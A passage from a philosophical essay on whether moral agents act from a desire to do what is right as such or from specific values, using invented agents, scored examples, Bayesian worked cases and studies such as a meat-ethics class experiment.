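Suppose Rosa's suppositional desires match the two theories' scores. Overall, her desire to give to her family still has a strength of 40, but it has a strength of 60 on the supposition that the family theory is true. She can use the 60 when considering what she would do if she learned that the theory was true. She then expects 436 points if she can learn which theory is true and, like Diana, would sacrifice up to 12 points to find out. Makins borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Bradley about someone who wants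 to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains. A weather forecast would clearly be useful to that person.

Bradley's account of suppositions offers a way to distinguish this Rosa's motive from Diana's, even though what Rosa wants now depends on which moral theory is true. As Makins reports it, a supposition is the standpoint from which someone evaluates an option and is not part of what she evaluates. Rosa could therefore adopt the standpoint of the family theory and want her relatives to be secure, without wanting anything under the description "right". But Bradley also thinks that we can't meaningfully compare desires across different suppositions, and Rosa has to compare them to reach 436. Makins replies that such comparisons can be difficult without being meaningless.

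Makins designed his account for people who are not perfectly conscientious. He thinks it can keep an improbable theory from determining someone's choice just because its stakes are so high. Even supposing that the impartial theory is true, the lottery winner might want to give to the charity with a strength of only 100. She would still choose the charity, by 64 points to 40, and learning the truth would still be worth 12 points to her.

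A second-order desire to want what is right could also make Rosa welcome the truth. But for Rosa to match Diana, this desire would have to add 242.4 points in the lottery case and a different amount in the foundation case. She would match Diana reliably only if the desire's strength varied with the theories' scores.

Weatherson thinks people can have a reason to inquire into morality without wanting to do what is right as such. In a passage Sepielli quotes, he says people deciding what to do are often trying to reconcile conflicting values. A lottery winner who cared about both strangers and her relatives might think harder in order to reconcile those concerns. Sepielli asks why an interest in reconciling one's values should be any less fetishistic than an interest in what is good. He also thinks we sometimes ought to inquire because the answer is uncertain, much as medical researchers ought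 to keep studying a supplement while its effects on health are unknown, even if some of them already happen to be right.

### Taking a moral adviser's word

When the winner was offered the truth, she learned which theory was correct, and so which features of the gifts mattered. A moral adviser might tell her only which gift was right. Following such advice looks like strong evidence of a de dicto motive, because the adviser has given her no other reason to act on it.

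MacAskill and colleagues imagine an agent choosing between button A and button B. Pressing either is right according to one moral theory, but according to another, pressing A is right and pressing B is wrong. She knows these verdicts but nothing about what the buttons do, except that their effects are not exactly alike. The example is meant to show that a conscientious person can sensibly prefer A. It also distinguishes Diana, who presses A, from agents who care only about particular features, such as someone's suffering or a broken promise, and who know of no such feature to respond to here.

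Advice about the lottery money would be a poorer test. If a perfectly reliable adviser tells the winner to give to her family, she can infer that the family theory is true, because the impartial theory favours the charity. Rosa's concerns then change to match her new belief, and she gives to her family, as Diana does.

Diana might also ignore a good adviser. Suppose the adviser is right 95% of the time, whichever theory is true, and recommends giving to the family. Diana's credence in the impartial theory falls from 40% to about 3%, but the stakes under that theory are so high that the charity still scores about 73 and the family about 58. She would change her gift only if the adviser were right more than 97% of the time.

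Hicks mentions acting on a trusted friend's advice as another way to deal with moral uncertainty, and finds it implausible that someone who does this is failing to respond to moral reasons. Julia Markovits, a philosopher Hicks discusses, thinks that a justified belief that an act is right can itself be a reason to do it, just as a reliable authority's advice can. If they are right, deferring to an adviser can be reasonable, but an observer cannot infer the motive from the deference, because some people follow advice to please the adviser or because they are afraid to disagree.

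Someone who cares only about particular features may still act on a moral verdict that comes without an explanation. If a trusted adviser says that pressing button B is wrong, Rosa may suspect that it would hurt somebody and avoid it for that person's sake. To rule this out, the adviser would have to describe all the effects of both buttons, and these would have to be equally good in terms of everything Rosa cares about. If the adviser still said that pressing B was wrong, without explaining why, Diana would press A and Rosa would have no preference. This assumes that Rosa's new concerns always attach to features she can identify. If Smith is right that a rational person's judgement motivates by itself, believing the adviser could be enough to make Rosa want to press A.

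## New dilemmas, conflicts between values and lapses of affection

Few people ever receive a moral verdict without an explanation, but everyone sometimes faces a new kind of choice or a conflict between two things they care about. In these cases, one might expect Diana, who wants to do what is right as such, to choose differently from Deirdre, whose specific values never change.

Neither novelty nor conflict is enough to make the two women choose differently, though. The proof that they choose alike covers any option whose features they weigh in the same proportions, whether or not they have met one like it before. Telling a friend a painful truth involves a conflict between honesty and the friend's welfare, and with weights of 3 and 2 both women resolve it in the same way.

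### Two scoring rules that agree on every past choice

Past choices can make two sets of weights look more alike than they are. Suppose that Diana's theory still gives honesty a weight of 3 and her friend's welfare a weight of 2, while Deirdre gives them weights of 3 and 1.8. Only morality is at stake, and saying nothing scores 0. So far, every painful truth has lowered the friend's welfare by at most one unit or by at least two. Then a truth comes up that would lower it by 1.6 units.

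| Loss of welfare | Diana's score for telling the truth | Deirdre's score for telling the truth | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.1 | Both tell |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | Both tell |
| 2 | −1 | −0.6 | Both say nothing |
| 3 | −3 | −2.4 | Both say nothing |
| 1.6 (new) | −0.2 | 0.12 | Diana says nothing, Deirdre tells |

The new truth is less extreme than some of the old ones. A truth that caused the friend a loss of ten units would be far outside their experience, but Diana and Deirdre would both withhold it, with scores of −17 and −15. They disagree about the new truth because its loss of 1.6 units falls between the point where Diana stops telling the truth, 1.5 units, and the point where Deirdre does, about 1.67.

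Two rules can also differ in form. Deirdre's sympathy might grow with the number of people in trouble, but only up to ten, while Diana's theory counts everyone equally. Their choices will match as long as neither has to consider more than ten people at once. But if they have to choose between helping ten neighbours and helping a thousand flood victims who are equally badly off, Diana helps the flood victims and Deirdre has no preference.

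These disagreements again come from the weights, not the motives, so an observer who doesn't already know which theory the woman accepts can't learn about her motives from the new case.

Suppose a stranger knows that the woman's theory gives honesty a weight of 3 and welfare a weight of 2, and that she is either Diana or someone with fixed values of her own. If a fixed agent's weight for honesty is also 3, the familiar choices show only that her weight for welfare is between 1.5 and 3. The stranger thinks that this weight is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and that the two motives are equally likely. Diana would certainly say nothing about the new truth, but so would 75% of the possible fixed agents, so the woman's silence raises the odds only to 4 to 3 in favour of Diana. If she then tells a truth that reduces welfare by 1.45 units, as Diana would, only about 13% of the possible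 fixed agents fit both choices, and the odds rise to nearly 8 to 1. A pair of dilemmas just either side of the theory's dividing line therefore gives much better evidence than a single dilemma or a spectacular one. But the pair shows only that the woman probably follows her theory closely, and Rosa would do that too, because her specific values change with her moral beliefs.

### Features without a weight

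Some situations contain a feature that one of the agents has never weighed. Suppose the friend with the terrible voice has died, and had once asked that nobody keep the recordings of her singing. Each agent made no promise and would like to keep them, which is worth 1 point to her. If Diana's theory gives 2 points to respecting the wishes of the dead and Deirdre's values give such wishes no weight, Diana destroys the recordings and Deirdre keeps them.

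The gap could just as easily be in Diana's theory. If Deirdre were moved by her dead friend's wish, she would destroy the recordings, while Diana would keep them if her theory gave the wish no weight. So responding to a new feature is not a sign of the de dicto motive.

A weight of zero is also different from an undefined weight. If Deirdre is sure that she doesn't care about the wishes of the dead, her other desires determine her choice. If she has never considered whether she cares, the model makes no prediction, and she may find out only when she is holding the match. Diana's theory may leave the weight undefined too, but she still wants to do what is right, so she has a reason to find out what that is.

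Specific values can also fail to settle what to do when they conflict. Carbonell imagines a mother who wants to save her daughter from an attacking cheetah and also wants not to harm the cheetah. Carbonell suggests that choosing between these wishes may require the mother's standing desire to do what is right. Most mothers would not need that desire, because their concern for their daughter would be so much stronger. The suggestion is more plausible when two concerns are about equally strong, or when someone doubts that the strength of her concerns is a good guide to what she should do.

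Carbonell's comparison of rightness with a student's final grade helps explain that doubt. A teacher who cares about both essays and exams needs a formula to combine the marks, and she chooses one that reflects how much she thinks each piece of work ought to count. Deirdre's desires already have strengths, so in a sense she has a formula, but she has no further desire for it to be the correct one.

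### Wanting the facts and wanting to know what matters

Diana and Deirdre both want to know the facts. Carbonell describes a voter who doesn't know whether raising the minimum wage is right, because leading economists who care about the poor disagree. In Carbonell's view, this voter has no direct desire to vote either way, but her desire to do what is right makes her look for information.

Deirdre might seek it out too. If the economists disagree about whether a higher wage would help poor workers or put them out of work, anyone who cares about poor workers will want to know. Suppose the rise is equally likely to do 10 points of good or 10 points of harm, and keeping the present wage scores 0. Both women expect 0 if they vote without knowing and 5 if they can find out first, so both would sacrifice up to 5 points to find out.

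Both kinds of agent can also want to know what follows from a value they already hold. As Aboodi points out, someone who is certain which moral principles are fundamental can ask whether a further principle follows from them, and a direct concern for the fundamental principles is enough to motivate the question. For example, a person who cares about treating people fairly can wonder whether it is fair to pay younger workers less.

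Only Diana has an obvious motive to ask whether one of her underived values matters, or how much it matters compared with another. Suppose the economists agreed about the effects of a higher wage but disagreed about whether gains to the poor should count for more than equal gains to others. Deirdre's vote would not depend on the answer to that question.

### Simona's free afternoon

In *One Thought Too Few*, Aboodi (2016) builds an argument on this kind of inquiry. He describes Simona, a leader who must make a decision next week that may affect many people. The right choice depends on whether equality matters in itself. She has always thought it does but is no longer certain, and reconsidering would probably help her choose better. She can do so only tomorrow afternoon, and she has to set the time aside today. She is more curious, and less certain, about whether states can have property rights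 on the moon, but nothing she has to do soon depends on that.

Aboodi thinks that the best response, given what Simona knows, is to keep tomorrow afternoon for equality. He argues that only a de dicto motive would put a realistic person in a good position to decide this:

- Reconsidering a value involves a concern for the right answer, or at least for a justified one. Without that concern, a person may change her mind but has not really reconsidered anything.
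- Pure curiosity would supply the concern but not the timing. A Simona who only wanted better moral views might spend the whole week on the moon.
- A specific value would not do either. Wanting to promote equality gives her no reason to ask whether equality deserves promoting, and she can't expect an open-minded inquiry to serve equality, because it might go against it.
- If she wants to do what is right next week, she has a reason to take up the question that affects next week's choice, and to take it up in time.

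In a variant, Simona is sure that equality and happiness both matter in themselves, but they favor different options in a decision next week, and she doesn't know how to settle the conflict. Deirdre could act on whichever concern was stronger. Aboodi says that having the two concerns does not explain why someone would inquire instead. The inquiry might end in a general principle, a balance that suits only this case, or a coin toss between two acceptable compromises. Simona may therefore make the same decision Deirdre would have made, so how she spends the free afternoon is better evidence of her motive than what she decides.

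We could test the explanation by changing what depends on the answer. If someone cancelled next week's decision, Simona would keep thinking about the moon if she were moved by curiosity, but would lose her reason for choosing to think about equality if she were moved by the desire to act rightly. If the decision turned out to concern a lunar treaty instead, the desire to act rightly would lead her to switch to the moon. We would still have to rule out ordinary motives, since a politician may study equality because she expects journalists to ask about it.

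### Whether specific concerns could explain the inquiry

A defender of specific motives could say that one value can prompt us to question another. Aboodi agrees, but argues that this can't replace an interest in getting the answer right. He considers Isabel, who wants to reduce suffering and to keep her promises, and who can prevent suffering by breaking a promise. Her concern about suffering might well make her reconsider promises. But suppose she reasons only that keeping the promise would cause suffering, that she is free to change her mind, and that from now on she will hold that breaking promises is right when it reduces suffering. Aboodi compares her with someone who wants to stay in bed and decides that promises don't bind people who would have to get up early. Both adopt a belief because it suits them, without asking whether it is true. Concern about suffering also couldn't explain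 why someone would reconsider promises when they didn't conflict with anything else she wanted.

However, caring about specific values may involve more of this interest than the argument allows. Buss, who also examines the charge of "normative fetishism", maintains that every ideal, however substantive, has a thin, aspirational side. Someone who cares about being a good friend usually wants to be a truly good friend, and may ask whether her present idea of friendship is right. Carbonell likewise thinks the two kinds of desire may sometimes be the same when their object is an essentially moral value such as justice. If Simona wants to be just, she could ask whether justice requires equality, even if she has no wider desire to do what is right.

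Aboodi could answer that this Simona derives equality from justice, so she is asking what follows from a value she already holds. The same problem would return if she began to doubt justice itself. That seems correct, but it shows how hard it would be to find a real inquiry that no specific value could explain. An observer would have to know which of Simona's values were not derived from others, and Simona herself may never have thought about it.

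Another reply is that new values can arise without a de dicto desire to do what is right. Arnon Keren argued in an unpublished manuscript that people without this desire must lack either the desire to know their obligations or the desire to act on that knowledge. Aboodi objects that learning about an obligation might itself produce a new motive to fulfil it. *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do* (May 2013) defends a view of this kind, on which beliefs about what we ought to do can motivate us without an earlier desire.

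This reply explains how Simona might act after her inquiry, but not why she begins it, since today she has no new belief or value that could motivate it. Aboodi therefore points to the moment when she books the afternoon. Someone like Rosa, who knows that her values will follow her conclusions, still needs a reason to want those conclusions before next week.

Aboodi says that he cannot imagine a realistic psychology that would make someone without a de dicto motive inquire reliably into the right things at the right times. Rosa may have such a psychology. If she judges her options by Makins's suppositional desires, she values moral information as highly as Diana does, so she would choose the question with the most at stake and inquire into it in time. However, few people may be so systematic.

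He might also count Rosa's motive as de dicto, because he uses the term broadly. It covers wanting to do whatever best accords with all one's values, and wanting to act on whatever conclusion good deliberation would lead to. Aboodi reads Weatherson's *Running Risks Morally* (2014) as implicitly crediting good inquirers with the first motive when it describes them as trying to reconcile conflicting values. The two philosophers may therefore agree about what motivates Simona and disagree mainly about what to call it.

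What counts as "de dicto" still matters for Smith's argument against externalism, which relies on the claims that de dicto motives are always worse than direct concern and that externalists need such a motive to explain the voter. Aboodi argues that no single meaning of the term supports both claims. If it includes the wish to act on all one's values, some de dicto motives are virtuous. If it excludes that wish, externalists can use the wish to explain the voter without appealing to a de dicto motive.

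### The tempted spouse

In the cases so far, either two values conflict or an agent's moral view has a gap. An agent can also know exactly what is right while her feelings change. Lillehammer describes a woman, tired of her husband, who meets someone very charming at a party and is tempted to have an affair. She judges that this would be wrong because of her husband's feelings, but she is indifferent to them at that moment. Her standing desire to do what is right stops her.

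Suppose the affair would hurt her husband by 4 units, her theory gives his feelings a weight of 2, and its appeal to her is 5 points. Refusing scores 0.

| The evening of the party | Score for the affair | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Diana | −8 + 5 = −3 | Refuses |
| Deirdre, if she cares about her husband as usual | −8 + 5 = −3 | Refuses |
| Deirdre, if she is indifferent to his feelings | 0 + 5 = 5 | Has the affair |

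Diana refuses because the affair would be wrong. Deirdre ordinarily refuses too, because it would hurt her husband. When she stops caring about hurting him, she loses her reason to refuse, even though she believes as firmly as ever that the affair would be wrong. A smaller loss of affection might not change her choice, since with these numbers she gives in only if the weight she places on his feelings falls below 1.25.

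Rosa's choice depends on how her beliefs produce her values. If a belief creates a value only when she first forms the belief, as in Dreier's model, nothing restores her concern at the party, because she has not changed her mind about anything. If the belief sustains the value all the time, she never becomes indifferent. Smith's rational person would keep some motive to refuse, though perhaps not a strong enough one.

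The example depends on Lillehammer's stipulation that Deirdre has no specific desire to refuse. A real Deirdre might be tired of her husband and still hate lying, remember her marriage vows, or dread upsetting her children. Any of these could stop her. An observer who saw her go home alone would need to rule out these concerns before crediting her with a desire to do what is right.

### The father and his son

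In Lillehammer's other example, a father discovers that his son is a murderer. If he goes to the police, his son will die in the gas chamber, and if he doesn't, his son will get away with it. The father judges that going to the police is right, and he goes. Lillehammer asks why we should require anyone to have an underived desire to send his son to his death. He thinks that acting from a desire to do what is right could count in the father's favor as much as against him.

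The wife in the earlier example cares too little about someone, whereas the father's difficulty comes from caring very much about his son. If he had only Diana's motive, he would report his son because it was right. If he had only specific concerns, he would weigh his love for his son against his concern for the victim, the victim's family and anyone else his son might kill. He would go to the police if his concern for those people was stronger, and he would not need to want his son's death any more than Diana would. If his love was stronger, he would stay silent even though he thought this wrong.

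Reporting the son is therefore compatible with either motive. The example separates the motives only if the father's specific concerns together favour silence. Lillehammer's question brings such a father to mind. He loves his son and has never met the victim, but he goes to the police anyway. He is not a de dicto agent, since his love for his son is underived. He has both motives, and his desire to do what is right outweighs his love.

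### A desire that regulates the others

Carbonell proposes that most good people have both motives, which play different roles. Direct concerns motivate most of their everyday actions. The de dicto desire leads them to check their inclinations against general principles, helps them choose when their concerns conflict, makes up for direct concerns that are missing or weak, and keeps them looking for an answer when they don't yet know what is right.

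Carbonell describes someone who has often driven while short of sleep and comes to think it wrong. Her habits and inclinations have not changed, so at first she avoids driving tired only because she wants to do what is right. Someone who gives up watercolour painting for a more demanding moral life may need to rely on that desire for much longer. Deep commitments involve habits, skills and a sense of who one is, and Carbonell thinks it right that they are hard to give up. Jonas Olson calls this desire to do what is right, known as the de dicto desire, a "safety device".

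We can see what this proposal predicts by applying it to Copp's Dena, who has both motives. Suppose her desire to do what is right is strong enough to stop her from doing anything she judges wrong, and that she otherwise follows her specific concerns.

| Situation | Deirdre, with specific concerns only | Dena, with both motives | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend she loves is ill and lonely | Visits | Visits | Visits |
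| She is tempted to have an affair and indifferent to her husband's feelings | Has the affair | Refuses | Refuses |
| She now thinks it wrong to drive when sleepy, but still feels like driving | Drives | Stays off the road | Stays off the road |
| She can save her drowning husband only by steering her boat through twenty swimming children, and her love for him outweighs her concern for them | Steers through them | Holds back | Holds back |

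Dena acts differently from Deirdre only when her specific concerns would not lead her to do what she judges right, because they are absent, out of date, too weak or too strong. This prediction follows almost directly from the description of Dena, so confirming it would not show that real people resemble her. But an observer who wants to detect a regulating desire should look for such failures, and can learn little from kind acts towards people the agent loves.

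Carbonell says that when our desire to do what is right conflicts with our other desires, we can be sure that we are acting on moral reasons. That is too confident, at least for an observer. The sleepy driver might stay at home because she is afraid of crashing or of what her passengers would think. An observer also needs evidence, independent of the choice, that the specific concern had failed. If a wife has told a friend for weeks that she no longer cares how her husband feels, we have better evidence of her indifference than if we inferred it from her flirting.

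Dena and Diana act alike in every row of the table. We can tell them apart only by considering the opposite failure, in which someone stops caring about morality. If Diana stopped caring, she would have no moral motive left and would visit her friend only if she happened to enjoy it. Dena would still go, because she loves him. Losing the de dicto desire would affect all of Diana's moral conduct, whereas losing affection for a husband affects only how a woman treats him.

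The motive that an agent's conduct reveals can also change over time. Carbonell imagines a very good person who begins to help a group of hostile teenagers simply because it is right, before she cares about them. If she lost interest in morality in the first week, she would probably stop visiting, but if she lost it a year later, she might keep going for the teenagers' sake.

Aboodi notes in *The wrong time to aim at what's right* that the de dicto motive can have practical disadvantages, and slowness could be one. Someone who has to work out whether a rescue is right before she jumps into the water may reach her husband later than someone who jumps as soon as she sees him. Both choose the rescue, so the difference might appear in their timing but not in their choices. Diana would be just as quick if she had already settled the question.

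Olson thinks that a paragon of goodness would not need a standing desire to do what is right as a safety device, because her specific desires would be strong enough to make her act well in every case. If she had one anyway, it would never change what she did, so nobody could detect it from her choices. Carbonell doubts that anyone is like this. She thinks that even moral saints have gaps in their direct concerns, and that some of the commitments we most admire in them are too firm to change as soon as their beliefs do.

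## Drawing conclusions from a change or a refusal to change

After the teacher's lesson about welfare, the woman in the singing example either starts giving her friend false compliments or keeps telling the truth. A change suggests that she is Diana or Rosa, and no change suggests that she is Deirdre, but either inference can be mistaken.

Svavarsdóttir's example of Patrick shows that a refusal can have many explanations. Patrick seems to understand morality and sincerely accept moral conclusions, but he shows no sign of caring whether he acts on them. According to Wallace (2001), Svavarsdóttir treats his behaviour as something to investigate empirically, and thinks that anyone who rules out an explanation in advance must justify doing so. Patrick might have a moral motive too weak to ever affect his actions. Wallace suggests that he might instead be depressed, or might accept that helping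 strangers is obligatory but deny that this gives him any reason to help.

### Did she change her mind?

The woman may falsely say that the teacher convinced her. If she is Diana, she will still tell the truth as before because she is unconvinced, so an observer who believes the teacher convinced her will mistake her for Deirdre.

In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) looks back on an experiment that shows how easily this can happen. He presented seventh-grade pupils with an argument about comic books that went against their opinions, then asked them to write essays on their own views. Some pupils were strongly encouraged to support the argument and were certain to get an attractive reward if they did. Others had much more freedom. The first group's essays agreed with the argument more, but separate questionnaires showed that the second group's attitudes had changed more.

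An observer should therefore not reward agreement, and should check the new belief later and indirectly. If the woman now thinks that welfare deserves more weight, she should also judge other people differently, for instance by criticising a stranger who tells a friend a hurtful truth. Deirdre would criticise the stranger too, because her beliefs have changed even though her values haven't.

The check can't rely on how the woman treats her own friend. If the observer took her continued honesty as proof that she had never changed her mind, no result could count in favour of Deirdre. Svavarsdóttir makes a similar complaint about internalists who say that Patrick cannot really mean his moral judgements. She doubts they can rule him out without assuming that moral judgements must motivate, which is the question in dispute.

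### Did her beliefs about the facts change too?

Deirdre changes her conduct if the lesson alters her view of the facts, and even a purely moral argument can do this. In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe an experiment in which people read an essay arguing that the death penalty is either right or wrong in itself. Neither essay mentioned the penalty's good or bad effects. People who read that it was wrong came to see it as more immoral, and also as more likely to kill innocent people and less likely to prevent crime. Those who read the opposite essay moved the other way. Liu and colleagues think that people adjust their factual beliefs so that the acts they approve of also seem to have the best results.

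The same could happen with the singing. Deirdre first thought that the truth would lower her friend's welfare by one unit and a compliment would raise it by one. Suppose the lesson raises both estimates to 1.6 units. With her old weights of 3 and 2, the truth now scores 3 − 3.2 = −0.2 and the compliment −3 + 3.2 = 0.2, so she lies. Any estimate above 1.5 would have this result.

To catch this, the observer can ask her before and after the lesson how much the truth would hurt and how much a compliment would please. If her estimates have risen, he should check whether they and her old values are enough to predict the lie. If they are, her change in behavior is no evidence against Deirdre.

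### Weakness of will and self-interest

Diana might be convinced, want to do what is right, and still not act, in which case she would look like Deirdre. Milevski (2016), in *Weakness of will and motivational internalism*, discusses the argument that practical irrationality can completely defeat someone's moral motivation while leaving her moral appreciation intact.

Her other conduct should help explain why she hasn't changed. If she is depressed or weak-willed, she will probably also fail to do things she has thought right for years, and perhaps things that have little to do with morality, such as going to the dentist. If Patrick sees no reason to be moral, he would still keep his dental appointments. The most useful comparison is with an old duty about as difficult as the new one. If she reliably performs the old duty but not the new one, weakness of will is a less likely explanation.

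Self-interest can hide a change as well as prevent one. After the lesson, Diana scores the truth at −1, silence at 0 and the compliment at 1. If her dislike of lying lowers the compliment's score by 1.5, it drops to −0.5 and she says nothing. An observer who recorded only whether she lied would mistake this for a refusal to change, because she has stopped telling the truth while Deirdre still tells it. The observer should therefore record what she stops doing as well as what she starts.

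Flattery is more often pleasant than unpleasant, though, and the lesson may make flattery even easier if the woman's other friends attended and now approve of it. A second lesson, which teaches that the inconvenient act is right, would help, because someone who follows both lessons is not just doing what is convenient. For the same reason, Bosco's Sean, who votes against his financial interests after changing his mind, gives better evidence that he follows his moral beliefs than a voter who stands to gain.

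### Pleasing the persuader

Someone who wants the teacher's approval may lie after the first lesson and go back to telling the truth when the teacher retracts it. She behaves exactly like Diana, although she may not care about rightness at all.

Kelman distinguishes three ways of accepting influence. In compliance, a person accepts it to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, she accepts it to keep up a relationship that matters to her sense of who she is. In internalization, she accepts the new behaviour because it fits her own values.

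He tested the distinction on Black first-year college students, who each heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker appeared to control things the students wanted, one was attractive, one was credible, and the fourth was none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires. The speaker would see their answers to the first. He would not see their answers to the second, but the situation still reminded them of him. Neither was true of the third. The change in attitude depended on the speaker seeing the answers when he was powerful, on the students having him in mind when he was attractive, and on neither when he was credible.

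An observer can copy this design by watching what the woman tells her friend when the teacher will never find out and nothing reminds her of him. It also helps if someone other than the teacher delivers the retraction.

If the new conduct survives these checks, she is probably not trying to please the teacher. But people can internalize a change, in Kelman's sense, without acquiring new values. In a later experiment, he promoted a science education programme to some listeners by explaining how it would serve personal responsibility, a value he treated as already important to them. A fixed de re agent could accept such an argument, so the observer must still check the woman's beliefs about the facts.

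### People with both motives

Svavarsdóttir, Copp and Olson think that a good person can have both direct concerns and a desire to do what is right. Zhang quotes Svavarsdóttir's description of such a person as "considerate, compassionate, kind, loyal, and honest". If most good people have both motives, it is usually a mistake to ask whether a good person is Diana or Deirdre.

The person described earlier who has both motives lies after the lesson if her desire for rightness is stronger than her direct concerns. So lying would not show that she lacks direct concern for honesty, and refusing to lie would not show that she doesn't care about rightness.

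The balance between the two motives may differ from one relationship to another. In an example of Olson's that Bosco recounts, a host invites a self-absorbed friend to a party only because it would be wrong to make him so sad by leaving him out. The same host presumably invites her other friends because she likes them. We can detect this mixture by repeating the test with different people, different values and lessons of different strengths. A woman who follows the lesson with an acquaintance but not with her sister probably has both motives.

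Sometimes either motive would be enough by itself. Carbonell suggests that Williams's husband may love his wife enough to dive in at once, and may consult a moral principle only to be extra careful. His rescue is then overdetermined, so he would still save her if he lost either motive. An observer who saw him save her after he had lost interest in morality could conclude that his love was sufficient, but not that his moral motive had been absent or too weak to move him by itself.

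A person's mix of the two kinds of concern can also change with age. Bosco reports Svavarsdóttir's view that a concern that began with the desire to be moral can later become independent of it. Someone whose parents taught her to be polite to strangers because it was right may now be polite without thinking about whether it is right, so an earlier result about her motives may no longer hold.

### Asking the agent

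The woman's own account of why she lied is weak evidence, because she may be unable to feel which motive moved her. In *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, Sepielli points out that desires share no common feeling. Wanting to take out the rubbish feels nothing like wanting to escape from a burning building, and choosing chocolate ice cream over strawberry feels different from choosing it over a brine flavour. So it is hard to say what feeling would mark a de dicto motive. He adds that even if an uncertain person's motive did feel unusual, her uncertainty might explain the feeling.

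What she says also depends on how sure she is. In Sepielli's view, Martha mentions wrongdoing to avoid sounding certain about the cow's interests, and the same pressure affects the explanations people give themselves. A woman only half convinced by the lesson may say "it might be wrong to upset her" whether she is Diana or Rosa.

Vanity can distort the answer as well. Carbonell describes a goody-goody who cares more about her moral image than her moral impact. She presents herself as on a moral mission, and may even believe it. Someone who thought that good people act from love could deceive herself in the opposite way. This weakens Smith's own claim, reported by Bosco, that a strict utilitarian who gave up utilitarianism would not describe himself as moved by a desire to do whatever is right. Perhaps he would not describe himself that way, but he may be wrong about what moves him.

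The observer still needs to ask the woman what she believes about welfare and about her friend's feelings, because he can't control for those beliefs without her answers. He can also ask her beforehand what she would do if she came to think that lying was right, and later compare her prediction with what she does.

### A worked example

Suppose the observer initially thinks the woman is equally likely to be a de dicto agent, a responsive de re agent or a fixed de re agent. The teacher convinces her and she changes her conduct. He later convinces her that his argument was wrong, but she keeps the new conduct. The chances below are illustrative. The responsive agent is the most likely to keep the new conduct, because a value may remain after the agent gives up the belief that produced it.

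| | De dicto | Responsive de re | Fixed de re |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of changing after the lesson | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability once she changes | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Chance of persisting after the retraction | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Probability once she persists | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

Bayes' rule gives each new probability. After the lesson, for example, the probability that the agent is de dicto is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) = 0.47.

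The change makes it very unlikely that the agent is the fixed one, but leaves the other two possibilities equally likely. The persistence then favours the responsive agent by 4 to 1. She too would more often have gone back to her old conduct, but the odds depend on how much likelier persistence is for her than for the others.

If the woman had gone back to telling the truth, the probabilities would have been about 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06. Going back is much weaker evidence than persisting, since most responsive agents in this example also go back. It is also more likely, because once she has changed, the observer should give her only about a 24% chance of persisting.

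If a woman had refused to change, the probability that she was a fixed agent would have been 0.82. But suppose the lesson convinces only half of the de dicto and responsive agents, and the rest just say they agree. A tenth of the convinced agents still refuse to change, as do all of the unconvinced, so de dicto and responsive agents each have a 0.55 chance of refusing. The probability that someone who refuses is a fixed agent then falls to 0.45.

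Changes in factual belief can distort the conclusion even more. Suppose that, besides the one in ten fixed agents who change anyway, another three in ten change because the lesson makes them think the truth hurts more. The retraction concerns only the moral argument, so nine-tenths of this second group persist. A fixed agent's chance of changing is now 0.4, and her chance of persisting once she has changed is (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 0.4 = 0.7. If the other agents' chances stay the same, the final probabilities are about 0.12, 0.49 and 0.38. An observer who did not check the agent's factual beliefs would put the probability that she is fixed at 0.02.

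The observer also has to check that the retraction worked. Diana will go on lying if she still believes the original lesson. She might also persist out of habit. If habit gave every agent the same chance of persisting, the second step would not change the probabilities.

The list of hypotheses is incomplete too. It leaves out people with both motives. Howard also describes a third kind of desire, for acts of the right kind because of what makes them right, and this may not fit neatly under any of the three hypotheses.

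The second step depends most on the 0.4 chance that a responsive agent persists. A perfectly rational responsive agent loses the new value as soon as she gives up the belief, so she would persist only through the same sort of lapse as Diana, which has a chance of 0.1. All three chances are then equal, and the probabilities stay at 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05. If half of all responsive agents were perfectly rational and the rest had the original chance of 0.4, the average would be 0.25, and persistence would leave the probabilities at about 0.28, 0.69 and 0.03. To know how much a persisting habit of flattery should count, the observer needs evidence about how long people's values usually outlast the beliefs behind them.

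## What experiments on people and language models have found

The experiments closest to these tests were designed to find out whether an ethics class changes what students do, whether sympathy can make people unfair, or whether people want to be moral or only to appear moral. None was designed to tell Diana, Deirdre and Rosa apart, but the results can still count against some explanations of what people did.

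### Teaching students that eating meat is wrong

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) ran a test close to Arpaly's in four large introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. In about half of the discussion groups, students read an article by James Rachels, who argues that our enjoyment of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a short film with footage from factory farms. The other groups did the same with an article on giving to charity. The researchers analysed data from 1,143 students, though they could not fully randomise who studied which topic.

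About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed in an anonymous questionnaire that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained receipts for 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students made with their campus cards. They looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out small snacks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others.

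Of the three researchers, Cokelet and Singer had expected the students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change. He and Joshua Rust had found that philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat bad, but report eating it about as often.

One part of the experiment found no effect. The students received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and among the third who used them, 10% in each group bought something vegetarian or vegan. With so few vouchers used, this part could easily have missed a small effect.

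In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) then repeated the lesson with 730 students and also asked for their opinions beforehand. Among the 518 who answered both times, the share who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. This time, about half of the groups saw the film. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of these students, and compared them with 226 students who were not taking the courses.

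| Group | Larger purchases containing meat, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 study, taught about meat | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| 2020 study, taught about charity | 51.6% | 51.9% |
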